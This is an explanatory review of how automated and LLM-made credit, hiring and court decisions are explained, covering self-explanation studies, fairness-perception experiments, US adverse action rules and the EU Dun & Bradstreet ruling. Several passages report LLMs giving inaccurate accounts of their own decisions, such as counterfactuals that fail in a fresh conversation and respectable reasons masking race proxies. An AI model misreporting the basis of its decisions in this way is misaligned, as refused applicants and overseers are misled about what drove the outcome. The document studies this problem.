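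Asking the model what the person should change made almost no difference when Arunkumar tried it on three of the smaller models. Telling a model to name every rule worked better, raising recourse validity by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 open models that had scored below 90%. With this instruction, the small models' explanations cited an average of 4.6 facts instead of 3.3, and more of those facts were irrelevant. US guidance suggests that lenders stop at four reasons in a refusal letter, so a letter that follows it could still leave out a reason that matters.

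The most effective remedy was to calculate the reasons with software and give the model the full list. The same three models then gave recourse in 95% of cases on average. An organisation whose decisions follow written rules can already do this, and seems to have little reason to use the LLM to work out the reasons instead. When Gemma-4-31B was given only the application and the decision, without the rules, its rate fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on the housing cases.

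Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because it counts an explanation as a success if some change to the cited facts would lead to approval, even one the explanation doesn't suggest. Arunkumar therefore applied the changes the three models proposed when asked what the person should change. These changes led to approval for only 17–21% of the explanations, although 25–34% had recourse validity.

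Applicants could do nothing to reverse 86% of the housing refusals with several reasons, if facts such as citizenship or a past conviction are treated as fixed. An honest explanation would make clear to these families that reapplying is pointless, but Arunkumar didn't measure whether the models' explanations do this.

### Whether a model can predict its own decisions

When an LLM makes the decision itself, there is no rulebook from which to calculate the reasons. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests of the factors an LLM names. The first changes those factors and checks whether the output changes. The second keeps them, removes other information and checks whether the output stays the same. As in the housing case, the first test would miss factors when each is enough on its own for a refusal.

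An applicant is more likely to ask the model directly what would have changed its answer. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Mayne, Kearns and colleagues tested such answers on simplified predictions of income, house prices and heart disease. Each case had two to four facts, so the researchers could run the model on every combination and find the smallest change that altered its prediction. They then asked the model to edit the facts so that its prediction would change, and ran the edited case in a fresh conversation.

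When the seven models were free to suggest any change, their counterfactuals usually worked but changed much more than necessary. Those from OpenAI's o3 worked every time, but overshot the nearest successful change by 16% of the range of the data for income, 42% for house prices and 50% for heart disease. When asked to alter a house so that o3 would predict a price above $1.5 million, o3 described the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually suggested too small a change. In the income task, the average share of counterfactuals that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

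"You would have been approved with an income of £500,000" may be true, but it's useless to a refused borrower. "You would have been approved with £2,000 more" is much more tempting, but she may spend a year earning the extra money and be refused again.

The reasoning models, at least, picked the nearest of four options 98–100% of the time, so arithmetic wasn't their difficulty. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of thought and found that the model treated the decision as some other model's and never addressed what its own answer would be. This is only suggestive, since a chain of thought may not reflect what produced the answer. Telling the model to predict its own decisions raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

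Whether a counterfactual works can also depend on whether it is checked in the conversation that produced it. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tested seven open models on tasks that included hypothetical decisions about loans and medical treatment. In those decisions, five of the models produced counterfactuals that worked 84–90% of the time, while the rates for the other two were 33% and 37%. In a separate income-prediction task, counterfactuals from a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters worked 53% of the time in a fresh conversation, but 99% of the time when the model's original answer and the request for a counterfactual were still in view. A borrower who asks a chatbot in the same conversation whether it would now approve the loan could therefore be told yes, even if a new application with the same details would be refused.

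Larger models may be better at finding edits that reverse their own decisions. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to edit film reviews and short factual passages so that their own classification would change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. For Llama models editing reviews, it rose from 4% for the smallest to 89% for the largest. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original text, but they didn't test whether smaller edits would have worked. The models that Mayne and colleagues tested also succeeded nearly every time when there was no limit on how much they could change, so larger models may not solve the harder problem of finding the smallest change that reverses a decision.

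Asking the models to identify the decisive words before editing made their edits smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked as important, but it didn't reliably make the edits work. The success rate of Qwen's largest model on the reviews fell from 94% to 83%. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a reader while becoming a worse guide to what the model will do.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's self-explanations helped people predict its answers to altered questions, although the benefit depended on how the researchers altered the questions. Someone whose predictions improve may still not know whether £40,000 or £45,000 would be enough to reverse a refusal.

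In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change their behaviour. The models' predictions also improved on kinds of prompts they hadn't trained on. The researchers point out that anyone with access to a model can also make the edit and see whether the behaviour changes. In one of their cases, Gemma misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed two of the code's parameters.

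A lender should likewise run each altered application many times in fresh conversations, because an LLM may not give the same answer twice, and tell the applicant only what the runs support. Testing 20 alterations 30 times each would take 600 runs, a modest cost for a mortgage decision. The results apply only to the model as it was when tested, so a borrower who needs a year to raise her income would also need the lender to keep that model or promise to honour the income figure it gave her.

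### Which errors a counterfactual can expose

The discussion so far has assumed that the applicant accepts the refusal and wants a better result next time. Huang and Grote ask what a counterfactual offers someone who thinks the refusal was wrong. The kind of error determines whether the counterfactual offers enough to trigger a review.

Discrimination is the most promising case for using an explanation to reverse a refusal. Suppose an employer's model rejects Kenji but would have accepted him if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. He can use the first counterfactual to succeed next time, and the second as grounds to demand that the employer revoke the decision. A search for the smallest change that would reverse the decision may find only the first. Software designed to give useful advice would leave out the second because Kenji can't change his race. One counterfactual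 will therefore rarely serve both recourse and contestation, and an employer that chooses which one to send can withhold the one that supports a challenge.

A person may also need facts beyond the counterfactual to reverse a refusal. Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, after he took a personality test. To challenge them, he would have needed to know that a better result would have got him an interview, and also to show that his illness explained his result and had little to do with the job.

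A model can also be accurate in general and wrong about one person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that the model would have rated him low-risk if he weren't vegan. Linking veganism to fatigue is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause excess iron. The counterfactual exposes the error only to someone who knows how both his diet and his disorder affect iron. The hospital also has to provide the counterfactual that points to the error, and if it knew where its model went wrong, it would probably have fixed the model.

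When a bank's data is wrong, counterfactuals help the applicant only by luck. Suppose Aisha earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,500 of it towards her debts, a ratio of 30%. The bank has her income as $3,000, calculates 50%, and refuses her a mortgage because the ratio is too high. If it tells her that a ratio below 40% would have brought approval, she can see that something is wrong, but if it tells her that a larger deposit would have worked, she may start saving for one. Huang and Grote sensibly conclude that the bank should ask her to confirm the data it holds on her.

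This wouldn't catch every faulty computation. If the bank had the right income and debts but used the wrong formula, Aisha would confirm the figures and the error would remain. The bank would also have to show her the ratio it calculated.

The last kind of error is a badly chosen target, such as a model that predicts a patient's health costs when the hospital wants to predict health needs. Huang and Grote treat this as a question about whether anyone should use the model at all, which is for its developers and the institution to answer. A counterfactual could still help a patient notice the error. If she learned that higher medical bills last year would have qualified her for extra care, she might well suspect that the model was measuring the wrong thing. But correcting her file won't help, because the model is doing what its developers built it to do.

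### Letting people question the model

Since no procedure can pick the right counterfactual for everyone, Huang and Grote propose letting people choose their own. A refused applicant could ask the model a limited number of questions, such as "what if I had scored higher on the personality test?", and learn whether the decision would have changed. This takes the choice away from the institution and lets applicants use what they know about themselves. Behm, for example, knew about his illness and had job reports showing that it hadn't affected his work.

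The limit exists because someone who can ask unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer private information from its answers. But a person can quickly use up a small allowance of questions, because a refusal may depend on a combination of attributes. For example, a model might reject a non-white woman when it would have accepted a white man, even if changing only her race or only her gender would not have helped. Testing every combination of changes takes three questions for two attributes and 31 for five, even if each attribute has only one alternative.

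Arunkumar's rule raises a further difficulty, which Huang and Grote don't discuss. Suppose Kenji's race and his lack of a licence are each enough for the model to reject him. If he asks what would have happened if he were white, he will be told that he would still have been rejected, and he could easily conclude that his race made no difference. To discover that it did, he would have to ask about a licensed applicant of his own race and then about a licensed white applicant, and he would only think of this if he already knew that the licence mattered. People would therefore learn more from their questions if the institution first told them every other reason it had found for the refusal.

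A test that finds no effect of race can also mislead with LLMs, because an application with no entry for race may still contain clues to it in a name, an address and a letter. To change the applicant's race, a tester must decide which of these to rewrite. Wachter and colleagues make a related point about counterfactuals found by software. One that changes a person's race is evidence that race affected the decision, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that it was irrelevant.

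Huang and Grote accept that many people won't know what to ask, and they recommend case workers, as Vredenburgh does in her argument for self-advocacy. A case worker who had seen many refusals from the same model would know which questions tend to reveal something useful. Case workers are probably the most valuable part of the proposal, and the most expensive. They could also ease the privacy problem, because an institution could safely let an independent adviser with a duty of confidentiality ask more questions than a member of the public.

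Other drawbacks are harder to avoid. Applicants who learn how a model works can adjust their applications to suit it, and Huang and Grote note that already privileged people are better placed to do this. They leave open how large such drawbacks can acceptably be, and they don't test whether refused applicants would find real errors within a fixed number of questions. Researchers could test this by planting known errors in a model's decisions and counting how many people find them, with and without a case worker.

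## Experiments on whether explanations make decisions seem fair

People who think a refusal was fair probably won't look for an error in it, even if they could find one. Psychologists were studying what makes decisions seem fair long before courts and lenders used AI. In the account Allan Lind and Tom Tyler developed from the 1980s onwards, people judge a procedure by four things: whether they can put their side (voice), whether the decision-maker applies the rules without bias (neutrality), whether they are treated politely and their rights are taken seriously (respect), and whether the people in charge seem to be sincerely trying to do the right thing (trustworthy motives). *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also includes intelligible explanations in its summary of Tyler's account.

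Defendants who thought the procedure was fair were much more willing to accept a ruling against them. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) point out in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that people also obey the law partly because they see it as fair. These findings concern how fair a procedure seems. The philosophical theories of procedural justice described earlier concern whether it is fair, which can easily differ from how it seems.

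### Losing a case with an explanation

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested whether explanations make an unfavourable court ruling easier to accept when AI helped to make it. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, 859 UK adults imagined receiving such a ruling. One group learned how the AI worked, another how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

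Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable (cognitive trust) from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Emotional confidence in the process rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation. Both groups given explanations still leaned towards appealing, with averages above the middle of the scale.

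The difference between 4.46 and 4.33 is strikingly small. An explanation of how an AI system works needn't contain anything about the litigant's own case, yet it produced 86% of the reduction that an explanation of the recommendation did.

The researchers attribute the results to people feeling more fairly treated when they received an explanation. Feeling respected mattered most, accounting for 61–72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says explanations "signal that the court respects people's need to understand the process". The percentages are less certain than the main results because the researchers controlled who got an explanation but not who felt respected. Some participants may have reported feeling respected because they already trusted the process.

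If respect really is the main reason explanations work, a courteous text might have much the same effect whatever it contains.

### Fewer appeals, but against which rulings

A fall in appeals can help litigants with hopeless cases, who avoid months of waiting and a lawyer's fees, and it gives the court more time for other people. But the wish to appeal might fall just as much among people who should have won, and an explanation is supposed to help them contest the ruling.

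Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and 60% appeal if they get no explanation. The table compares two explanations that each reduce the share who appeal to 44%.

| What the losing side receives (illustrative) | Appeals against the 900 right rulings | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Share who appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 540 | 60 | 60% |
| An explanation that makes everyone less inclined to appeal | 396 | 44 | 44% |
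| An explanation that helps people recognise errors | 360 | 80 | 44% |

The first explanation leaves 16 more people with a wrong ruling that nobody reviews, and the second leaves 20 fewer. Readers can't see this difference if an experiment reports only the average wish to appeal, and the Dublin press release doesn't mention any comparison between right and wrong rulings. Experiments on doctors have the same problem when they report only how often doctors agree with a model.

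### Reasons with nothing in them

One way to test whether explanations make decisions seem fair is to give people a placebic explanation, which contains no useful information. Henning and Langenbach (2024) did this with 4,250 German adults in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*. Each participant read about three people whose requests a public authority had refused: an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a bilingual daycare place near her home, and a student applying for a master's degree.

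The letters came in five versions. In the daycare case, one contained only the refusal. The placebic version added that the authority allocated places according to "the applicable regulations". A third version gave the general criteria, such as the capacity of the chosen centres. The other two gave the criteria and a reason specific to the case, either that the centres the mother had chosen were full or that she could have been offered a place if she had considered centres further away. Half the participants read letters with a human signature, and the rest read that the decision was fully automated.

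The table shows how much each reason raised the average fairness rating on a seven-point scale, compared with a letter that gave no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" | +0.39 | +0.30 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| What caused the result | +0.82 | +1.22 |

People distinguished between an empty reason and a specific one, but the empty reason still produced about a quarter of the best reason's improvement for automated decisions and nearly half for human decisions. When a human had rejected the student, the empty reason did about as well as the specific ones and better than the actual criteria.

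Specific reasons also reduced people's preference for human decisions. When they were given no reason, people rated automated decisions 0.58 points lower than human ones, but the difference fell to about 0.2 points when they were given a specific reason.

In the daycare case, participants thought the letter about full centres was fairer than the one about centres further away, although only the second letter tells the mother what she could do differently. Perhaps the second letter seemed to blame her. A lender that chose its explanations by how fair they seemed could therefore end up with less useful ones. In the other two cases, though, the difference in perceived fairness between reasons a person could act on and reasons they couldn't wasn't significant.

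Participants in Henning and Langenbach's experiment could not check whether a reason was true, so a false reason in the same words would have received the same rating. The experiment therefore shows that people value specific reasons, but it does not show that they value accurate ones.

### True information about an unfair model

In a more recent experiment, reported in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that was certainly unfair. It predicts that every Black man will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Because most people pass, the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone will pass would be right 94.8% of the time.

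The 83 participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. The first group saw only the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background, including the name of the prestigious university where the model was developed. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. A third group saw all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others and profiles of three similar people from the data. The information was accurate, but it left out that the model used only race and gender. The profiles of similar people showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide the pattern.

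Participants with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others, and trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In that group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. The group with the least information also rated the model's fairness towards different races at 3.9 out of 7, while the other two groups both rated it 4.8. No one in any group fully worked out what the model was doing.

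Each group had fewer than 30 people, and the groups' ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics didn't differ significantly. But the experiment comes closer than the others to answering the question about wrong rulings. More explanation made people less likely to notice that a decision process was unjust. Nothing in the explanation was false, so a check for false statements wouldn't have caught the problem.

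Refused applicants have an advantage over these participants because they know things about themselves that the model doesn't. An experiment on people who used AI advice suggests that such knowledge doesn't fully protect people from being swayed by an explanation. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, but they still agreed with it more often when they could see its reasoning. They agreed 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one.

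### When the result matters more than the explanation

Not every experiment finds that explanations make decisions seem fairer. In *AI Resource Allocation*, Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025) analysed the responses of 929 participants in Germany, who were told that they were each testing an AI system with 40 other people. The system supposedly allocated tasks at work, working-time arrangements, allotment gardens and kindergarten places. Participants entered their preferences, waited while the other (fictional) people entered theirs, and learned whether they had got what they wanted. Each participant got a good result in two of the four cases.

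Before each result, one group saw no explanation, another saw a short list of the factors the AI had considered, and a third saw a technical description with a diagram of a neural network. Esch and colleagues expected the short list to work best, especially after a bad result.

Whether people got the decision they wanted had the strongest effect on how fair they thought the system was, how much they trusted it and whether they accepted its decisions. Explanations made no detectable difference on average. For acceptance, a statistical model in which explanations had no effect fitted the data about 330 times better than one in which they did. There was also evidence that explanations didn't make people react less negatively to a bad result. Such ratios depend on how large an effect researchers consider possible beforehand. Esch and colleagues used their software's default assumptions, so they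 may have missed a small effect.

The contrast with the Dublin experiment is less sharp than it looks. Everyone in the Dublin scenario lost, so that experiment can't show whether an explanation matters more than winning. In Germany, each person experienced both good and bad results, which probably made the difference between them more noticeable. The German explanations also didn't include the reason a particular person had lost, and Henning and Langenbach found that specific reasons did the most to make a refusal seem fair.

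Losing a court case also differs from losing an allotment. Neither experiment is enough to conclude that explanations always or never placate people.

### Hearings, appeals and human oversight

Earlier experiments compared explanations with other parts of a procedure. Chen and colleagues asked US participants to evaluate proceedings in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing. The researchers varied whether a human or an AI judge decided, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

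Participants thought human judges were fairer than AI judges, but a hearing made the process seem fairer with either. An AI judge that held a hearing and gave an understandable decision could seem as fair as a human judge who did neither. An exploratory analysis suggested that people preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough, and less because they doubted that an AI could understand litigants or give them a voice.

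This can be consistent with the importance of respect in the Dublin results, because Chen and colleagues examined why people prefer human judges to AI, while the Dublin researchers examined why explanations increase trust in a process that already uses AI. People might doubt an AI judge because they expect mistakes, and still feel better about losing if an explanation makes them feel respected.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) showed 267 people a fictional process for approving a loan for a home or a holiday. The descriptions varied in whether the process included explanations, a human who looked for the algorithm's mistakes, and a right to contest the decision. Explanations raised ratings of informational fairness, which concerns the information people receive, and the right to contest raised ratings of procedural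 fairness. Both ratings were linked to how fair the process seemed overall. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight or the size of the stakes made a difference.

A lender can't assume from this that an explanation will make up for the lack of an appeal. Offering an appeal doesn't guarantee that people feel heard, either. Some of Yurrita and colleagues' participants gave low ratings for voice and for influence over the result even when the process included an appeal. In an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Yurrita and colleagues cite, none of the appeal designs made decisions seem fairer.

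Yurrita and colleagues also describe a study by Schoeffer and colleagues, in which explaining outcomes made people feel better informed but led them to question how the procedure worked. This should reassure anyone worried that explanations placate applicants. An explanation that names the factors behind a refusal gives people something definite to object to, unlike a reference to the applicable regulations.

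A later study, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025), found that human involvement does make decisions seem fairer, but the effect depended on who the decision-makers were, what kind of model they used and where the data came from. People can be involved at many points besides the final decision, so a promise that "a human checks every case" may be too vague to be reassuring.

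### What people say they need in order to contest a decision

Yurrita Semperena also interviewed people about a system that a public authority might use to identify illegal holiday rentals, because fairness ratings don't measure what would help someone object to a decision. The interviewees wanted help understanding the decision, support from others when they challenged it, and a process in which responsibility didn't fall on one person.

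These needs are hard to meet with a better letter. The interviews suggest that people's ability to contest a decision depends on their dealings with officials and third parties as well as on what they know. This supports Vredenburgh's proposal for free experts and Huang and Grote's for case workers, which had rested mainly on argument. But the interviews covered only one kind of public-sector decision, and someone refused a loan might care more about speed or privacy.

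Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people also need the reasons for having the system and for the way it is meant to work. These reasons help people decide whether to object to their own result or to the whole system, and so where to complain. Someone whom the authority has mistaken for a neighbour needs an official to correct the file, while someone who thinks the authority should not search rental advertisements at all needs a court or a politician. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* proposes a practical test that goes beyond explanation to whether the person can see how to challenge the decision and get a prompt, impartial reconsideration and a remedy.

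### What an imagined loss leaves out

A real litigant usually remembers what happened, so if a court's explanation cites a payment she never received, she knows the explanation is wrong. Participants who only imagine losing a case have no memories to check an explanation against. Experiments that rely on them may therefore overstate how readily explanations placate people who really were wronged.

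The experiments also measure intentions rather than actions. Clicking 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 is easy, while an appeal can involve fees, deadlines and months of worry. Some people who say they would appeal will give up when they see the forms, and some who felt calm in an online survey would be furious if they lost their home. The effect of respect could also fade. A polite, personal explanation may impress someone who has never had one from a court, but less so once LLMs write them routinely, even for parking fines.

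Researchers could remove some of these limits without involving real courts. They could give participants the facts of a dispute with a small sum of money at stake, base some rulings on a planted mistake, and vary whether the decision letter gives no reason, an empty reason or the real one. Participants would then decide whether to pay a fee to appeal. Some letters could also state how uncertain the model was. Huang and Grote don't count this as an explanation, but they think it could help someone challenge a decision.

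Courts could learn more by sending different letters to real litigants at random and tracking what happens, but they would have to choose the right measure. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice* (2026) reviewed the evidence on AI in UK administrative, civil and family justice. According to Jones (2026), in *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"*, AI's performance there is measured only by operational efficiency, not by whether it helps people deal with their legal problems. Judged by efficiency alone, both explanations in the example of the 1,000 losing litigants would be equally successful, because both reduce appeals from 600 to 440. But if reviewers decided every appeal correctly, successful appeals would fall from 60 to 44 with the first explanation and rise to 80 with the second.

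## Credit refusals: legal duties to give reasons and how they work in practice

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and since its 1976 amendments it has also required lenders to tell applicants why they were refused credit. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes and interprets. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it can give the reasons then or tell the applicant that she has a right to ask for them.

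### What a US notice has to contain

The adverse action notice has to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of this rule, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. If the lender based the refusal on a scoring system, it can cite only factors in the score and can't leave out a principal one. It has to cite "age of automobile" if that was a reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. In comments to members of Congress, the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2026) points out that a lender can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or of a qualifying score.

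Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

When software and people both assess an application, the reasons have to come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the software passed her and an officer then refused her, the lender must give the officer's reasons, even if the software had considered the same facts. If the software rated her borderline and the officer then refused her, the reasons must come from both. These rules are hard to apply when an LLM advises the officer. If the officer reads only the LLM's summary and agrees with its recommendation to refuse, the officer's reasons still have to relate to factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision", but the LLM's summary determined which factors the officer saw.

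The notice is meant to discourage discrimination and educate applicants. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments, which says applicants would benefit from knowing, for example, that they had lived in the area for only a short time, had recently changed jobs or were already overextended. They could then improve their position or correct a mistake.

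Those examples are more helpful than the official interpretation now requires. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short, and it needn't describe how or why any factor counted against her. Most people can guess the direction for length of residence. But Freiesleben and colleagues imagined a case in which asking for a larger loan raised the chance of approval. A notice that gave "amount requested" as the reason would be accurate, but the applicant would probably ask for less next time and reduce her chances.

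The first purpose depends on lenders knowing their own reasons. A loan officer who refuses someone because of her race has to lie in the notice, and the lie may come out in court. If an LLM refuses her because of clues to her race in her application, nobody at the bank may know, and the LLM can easily supply respectable reasons. The notice would still break the accuracy rule, but having to explain the decision wouldn't have deterred anyone.

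### The regulator's position on complex models

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they couldn't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying their technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". A second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), published in the Federal Register, covered the sample forms that lenders use. According to NCLC, the CFPB used it to stress that lenders must be especially specific when an algorithm uses data from outside the application, since applicants may not expect such data to count.

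The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, together with dozens of documents on other subjects. NCLC argues that this mass withdrawal wasn't a judgement on the merits of the guidance. NCLC campaigns for consumers, so one would expect it to take this view, but Shanklin and colleagues also conclude that the withdrawal left the statute and the official interpretation unaffected. Neither contains an exception for complicated software. A lender whose model can't yield accurate reasons is therefore no safer than it was in 2022, although it can no longer find a current circular that tells it so. (An old blog post, the CFPB's *Innovation spotlight*, still carries a note that the law doesn't permit such technology, under a warning that the page may be outdated.)

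*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a trade article, reports that the agency has since restored its position. According to the article, "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026 holds lenders responsible for giving accurate reasons even when their models are uninterpretable. I would not rely on this report, because its description closely matches Circular 2022-03, so the number and date may be mistakes. NCLC also quoted the withdrawn circulars when it argued for the same position in August 2026, which would be odd if the agency had issued a new one three months earlier.

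Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that a rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, even if nobody intended it. The rule keeps the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently because of race or sex. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development organisations sued over the changes on 29 October.

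Individual reasons matter more now that the effects test is gone. The audits that Karlan and Kugelberg prefer can still detect a difference in outcomes, but under the new Regulation B such a difference no longer shows a violation by itself. Someone has to show that the lender treated people differently because of a protected trait, and a notice that lists up to four factors without explaining how they affected the decision is weak evidence of whether the lender did.

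Other authorities remain active. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, and that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. Colorado goes further than federal law. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027 banks there will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse them, and give them a way to correct mistakes. This would help someone like Aisha, whose bank had the wrong income on file, more reliably than a list of principal reasons would.

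### How one bank's researchers would choose the reasons

Regulation B doesn't prescribe a method for picking reasons out of a scoring system, but its official interpretation describes two acceptable ones. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The two described methods are simple if each factor has its own points, but in a neural network the effect of one factor can depend on the others.

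Shanklin and colleagues, whose comparison of faithfulness measures came up earlier, examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for such models. The company later applied for a patent on it, which doesn't establish that it uses the procedure in its letters. The procedure has five steps:

1. Group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise. Several measures of credit history, for example, become one factor.
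2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Change the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's, and record how much each change raises the log odds of default that the model predicts.
4. Average each factor's effect over all the possible orders, as SHAP does.
5. Cite the factors with the largest averages.

The reason given for a refusal can depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Suppose a lender awards one point for every $1,000 of income and four for every year of credit history, and approves anyone with at least 74 points. An applicant with an income of $40,000 and three years of credit history scores 52. The table compares her with two people the lender would approve.

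| Reference (illustrative) | Points lost on income | Points lost on credit history | First reason in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only just approved: $42,000, 8 years | 2 | 20 | Credit history |
| Comfortably approved: $90,000, 10 years | 50 | 28 | Income |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports a reference close to the pass mark. An adverse action notice explains why an applicant was refused rather than approved, and the first method in the official interpretation compares her with people who only just passed. This reference also serves the educational purpose, because it shows where she fell short of qualifying. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this choice, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile for each input. The law favours the closer reference but does not strictly require it, because the interpretation also accepts a comparison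 with all applicants.

The law leaves open how to treat factors that count against an applicant only in combination. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's available credit) together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. If the factors are changed one at a time, utilisation changes after credit history in half of the possible orders and is assigned the whole 4. In the other half it changes first and is assigned nothing, so its average is 2.

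| Factor | Share under the bank's procedure | Fall in log odds if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

A notice that gave two reasons would cite late payments and inquiries. If the utilisation figure was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, although correcting it would help her more than anything in the notice.

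Ranking factors by the last column fails when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, because each would score zero and neither would appear in the notice. The bank's procedure would divide the penalty between them. The official interpretation forbids leaving out a principal reason but doesn't define "principal" for factors that interact, so a lender could defend either ranking. Shanklin and colleagues ask lenders who divide joint effects to justify doing so by the purpose of the notice. In their example, a notice with four reasons would avoid the problem by naming all four factors, but that wouldn't work for a model that used twenty.

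An LLM would make the procedure harder to apply. With ten factors, the averages depend on 1,024 combinations of the applicant's values and the reference values. Running each combination 30 times, to allow for variation in the answers, would take 30,720 runs per refusal. That may be affordable for a mortgage. If the LLM also reads a letter from the applicant, the choice of reference is less clear, because there is no standard letter from a person who only just qualifies.

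### The ten-euro phone contract

The leading European case on explaining automated credit assessments began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer known as CK. The operator refused because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy enough.

CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. When the law permits such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, she can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

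Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information, but the agency objected that the information was a trade secret. In 2019 a federal court found that the agency had told CK too little, because it had given her a score and explained only that it had combined certain socio-demographic data about her with equal weight. The city of Vienna was responsible for enforcing that judgment but declined to act, although the agency had told her nothing more. CK sued again. The second court noticed that the disclosed score suggested good creditworthiness, which made the refusal even harder to understand, and it asked the Court of Justice of the EU what the GDPR required.

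The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that a person in CK's position can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must allow her to understand which of her data the system used and how. The Court linked this right to Article 22, because people can't effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand it.

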